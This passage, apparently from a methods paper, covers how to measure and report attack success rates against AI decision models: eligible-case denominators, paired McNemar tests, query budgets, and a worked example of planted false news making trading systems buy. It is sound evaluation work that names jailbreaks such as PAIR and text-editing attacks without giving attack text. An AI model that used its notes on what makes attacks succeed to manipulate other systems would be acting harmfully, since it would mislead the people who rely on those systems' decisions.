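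Different systems have different eligible cases, so a tester can compare them using only the cases eligible on all of them. *JevBreak* has 990 cases, each pairing a record with the particular wrong answer the attack aims for. The number eligible ranged from 715 for GLiNER2.5, a small classifier, to 984 for version 1.14 of Jev, but only 641 were eligible on all seven models. Even the weakest model gets these cases right, so they are probably easier than average. Adding one inaccurate model removes cases for all the others and can change their rates.

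Wang, Chi and Jiang compared models two at a time, which keeps more cases. LEVER flipped 54% of the answers from laya, a small model, and 15% of Jev's on the 54 items that both had answered correctly. Jev's rate over all its own eligible items was 34.7%, so the unmatched comparison would have made the gap look half as large. Jev's rate was lower on the shared items mainly because they include no MuSR stories, which are too long for laya to read and on which Jev is most vulnerable.

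Once two systems share a set of cases, the tester can use a paired test. A case is discordant if the attack succeeds on one system and fails on the other. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each discordant case would be equally likely to go either way. *JevBreak* compared two versions of Jev on 981 shared pairs:

| | Attack succeeds on Jev 1.14 | Attack fails on Jev 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on Jev 1.13 | 251 | 107 |
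| Attack fails on Jev 1.13 | 57 | 566 |

Of the 164 discordant pairs, 107 were attacks that succeeded only against the older version. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired outcomes like these, gives (107 − 57)²/(107 + 57) = 15.2, a value that chance alone would reach about once in 10,000 tests. The newer version is more robust overall, with an attack success rate of 31.4% compared with 36.5% for the older version, although 57 attacks succeeded only against the newer version.

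The test assumes that the discordant cases are independent, but these aren't. The 981 pairs come from at most 240 records, since each record supplies one pair for each of its wrong answers, and the newer version's new failures were concentrated in one task. The evidence is therefore weaker than the 15.2 suggests. The test also ignores the 817 pairs on which the two versions agreed, so it should appear beside the two rates, not replace them.

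### Matching access and effort

An attack usually looks better when it gets more attempts. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues ran PAIR, a jailbreak in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to another, against a Qwen model. Standard PAIR succeeded on 40% of 60 harmful requests, compared with 45% for a method that randomly changes the request until a version works. With the same budget as the other attacks, 512 responses per request, PAIR reached 68%.

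Some published rankings still compare attacks without a common cap on queries. In *DecisionRobust*, an attack called Charmer beat every other text-editing attack on the four datasets where the benchmark used it, but it sent Jev an average of 5,756 queries per input, compared with 115 for the attack that misspells words. *DecisionRobust* reports these counts and states that it did not equalise them. A common cap would make the comparison fairer but might stop a slow attack just before it succeeds. Plotting success against the number of queries avoids having to choose one cap.

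An adversary can get more information from one interface than from another with the same number of queries. *JevBreak* attacked gpt-6-luna and succeeded on 88.2% of eligible pairs through an interface that returns a probability for every option, but on 76.5% through an ordinary chat interface that returns only an answer. With the probabilities, the adversary can see whether an edit is helping. Through chat, the attack had to estimate each probability from nine calls. The model may be harder to manipulate through chat, or successful edits may only be harder to find, and *JevBreak* notes that it can't separate the possible causes.

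"The same attack" is also ambiguous when two systems are compared. One option is to replay the same text, which favours any system the text was not written for. When *JevBreak* replayed text tuned on one interface of gpt-6-luna through the chat interface, the text succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% for text tuned on the chat interface. The other option is to run a new search against each system, which tailors the attack to each one but produces different attack texts.

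The choice of which model an attack is built against may explain why Jev looks fragile in one benchmark and robust in others. The edits in *DecisionRobust* were built against Jev. After the validity check, they flipped 36.6% of its correct decisions, compared with 12.5% to 22.5% for the five other models that received the same edits. *JevBreak* and Wang, Chi and Jiang searched for attacks against each model separately, and both found Jev the hardest to flip. The kinds of attack also differ, so tailoring may be only part of the explanation.

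Matching two attacks' access is harder than matching their effort. JevOut writes into the record itself, whereas LEVER can only add marked comments. Restricting JevOut to marked comments would make the comparison cleaner but remove the feature that might make it dangerous in practice.

### Eligible cases or all cases

Some of these difficulties disappear if the denominator is the same for every system. *JevBreak* prints a conditional rate for each model and, beside it, the model's accuracy under attack over all 240 records. A record counts as correct under attack only if the model gets it right in the clean run and the attack can't force any of the wrong answers. These are the results for five of the seven models, with the published shares converted to counts:

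| Model | Correct in the clean run | Conditional ASR | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 238 of 240 | 31.6% of 984 pairs | 95 of 240 |
| clef | 229 of 240 | 69.1% of 962 pairs | 21 of 240 |
| decider-4b | 218 of 240 | 78.9% of 908 pairs | 20 of 240 |
| gpt-6-luna | 228 of 240 | 88.2% of 950 pairs | 4 of 240 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 156 of 240 | 99.4% of 715 pairs | 0 of 240 |

Someone choosing a model can compare the values in the last column directly, because every model is tested on the same 240 records. The column shows how many decisions would still be right if an adversary tried every wrong answer. By the conditional rate, clef is ten points more robust than decider-4b, but almost the same number of decisions would still be right for both.

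A conditional rate can also make a poor model look good. In *DecisionRobust*, text edits had the lowest success rate against GLiNER2.5, at 11.4%. But that model answered only 49.6% of the inputs correctly when they were clean and 46.8% under attack. The accuracy of OpenAI's decision model fell much further, from 91.4% to 77.9%, but it was still right far more often. Likewise, in the trading experiment, Qwen3 had the higher conditional rate for false news and "buy", but GPT-4.1 had more flips per hundred days.

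Accuracy under attack mixes how often a model is right with how easily an adversary can flip its decisions, so a developer can't tell from a low figure which of the two to fix. The drop in accuracy doesn't separate them either. In *JevBreak*, the attack overturned every correct decision GLiNER2.5 made, yet the model's accuracy fell by 65 points, less than clef's 87.

A success rate with a fixed denominator measures exposure in use only if the test resembles the use. The 240 records are 15 from each of 16 tasks. Attacks succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time on every model when the task was to identify the file a software fix had changed, but less than 10% of the time against Jev when the task was to sort customer complaints. A company that only sorts complaints would learn little from the average across tasks. The average also comes from a test in which every record is attacked, and most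 systems are attacked much less often.

The all-case figure is closer to what a buyer needs when choosing between systems, and the conditional rate helps explain that figure. Papers can serve both purposes by reporting the counts.

### A reporting table

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation. Existing logs were not detailed enough for their case study, so they had to run new experiments. Readers could apply any of the remedies above if they had a file with one line per run, giving the case, the clean decision, the attacked decision and the number of queries, though a short table of counts is enough for most rates.

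Suppose a tester plants false stories to make two trading systems, A and B, buy on the same 200 days. Each day's story has three versions, which the tester runs separately. The counts are for the first version, except in rows labeled otherwise. The sham is a real article about an unrelated company.

| Count | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Days tested | 200 | 200 |
| Days without a usable decision | 0 | 0 |
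| Clean "buy" | 40 | 120 |
| Eligible days | 160 | 80 |
| Flips to "buy" | 48 | 32 |
| Losses (clean "buy", attacked "sell" or "hold") | 4 | 12 |
| Eligible days whose story failed the validity check | 10 | 5 |
| Flips on those days | 4 | 2 |
| Eligible days flipped by at least one of three versions | 72 | 40 |
| Successful attempts, all three versions | 96 of 480 | 60 of 240 |
| Flips under the sham | 8 | 8 |
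| Days eligible on both systems | 70 | 70 |
| Flips on those 70 days | 14 | 26 |
| Of these, flips on this system only | 4 | 16 |

The text beside the table should state the target, the threat model, the number of queries spent on writing the stories, and the rule for deciding what the clean decision was. Readers can then work out each rate for themselves:

| Rate | Calculation for A | System A | System B |
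|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline target rate | 40/200 | 20% | 60% |
| Conditional ASR | 48/160 | 30% | 40% |
| Flips over all days | 48/200 | 24% | 16% |
| All-case target rate | (40 − 4 + 48)/200 | 42% | 70% |
| Net change | (48 − 4)/200 | 22 points | 10 points |
| Conditional ASR, invalid flips counted as failures | (48 − 4)/160 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Conditional ASR, invalid stories left out | (48 − 4)/(160 − 10) | 29.3% | 40% |
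| Per-sample rate, three versions | 72/160 | 45% | 50% |
| Per-candidate rate, three versions | 96/480 | 20% | 25% |
| Conditional ASR of the sham | 8/160 | 5% | 10% |
| Conditional ASR on shared eligible days | 14/70 | 20% | 37.1% |

System B is easier to flip on a day when it would not have bought, and the gap is wider on the 70 days the two systems share. On 20 of those days the attack flipped only one system, and on 16 of the 20 that system was B. Two equally vulnerable systems would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, about 1% of the time. The adversary still gains more purchases from system A, because A has twice as many eligible days and loses fewer of its clean purchases.
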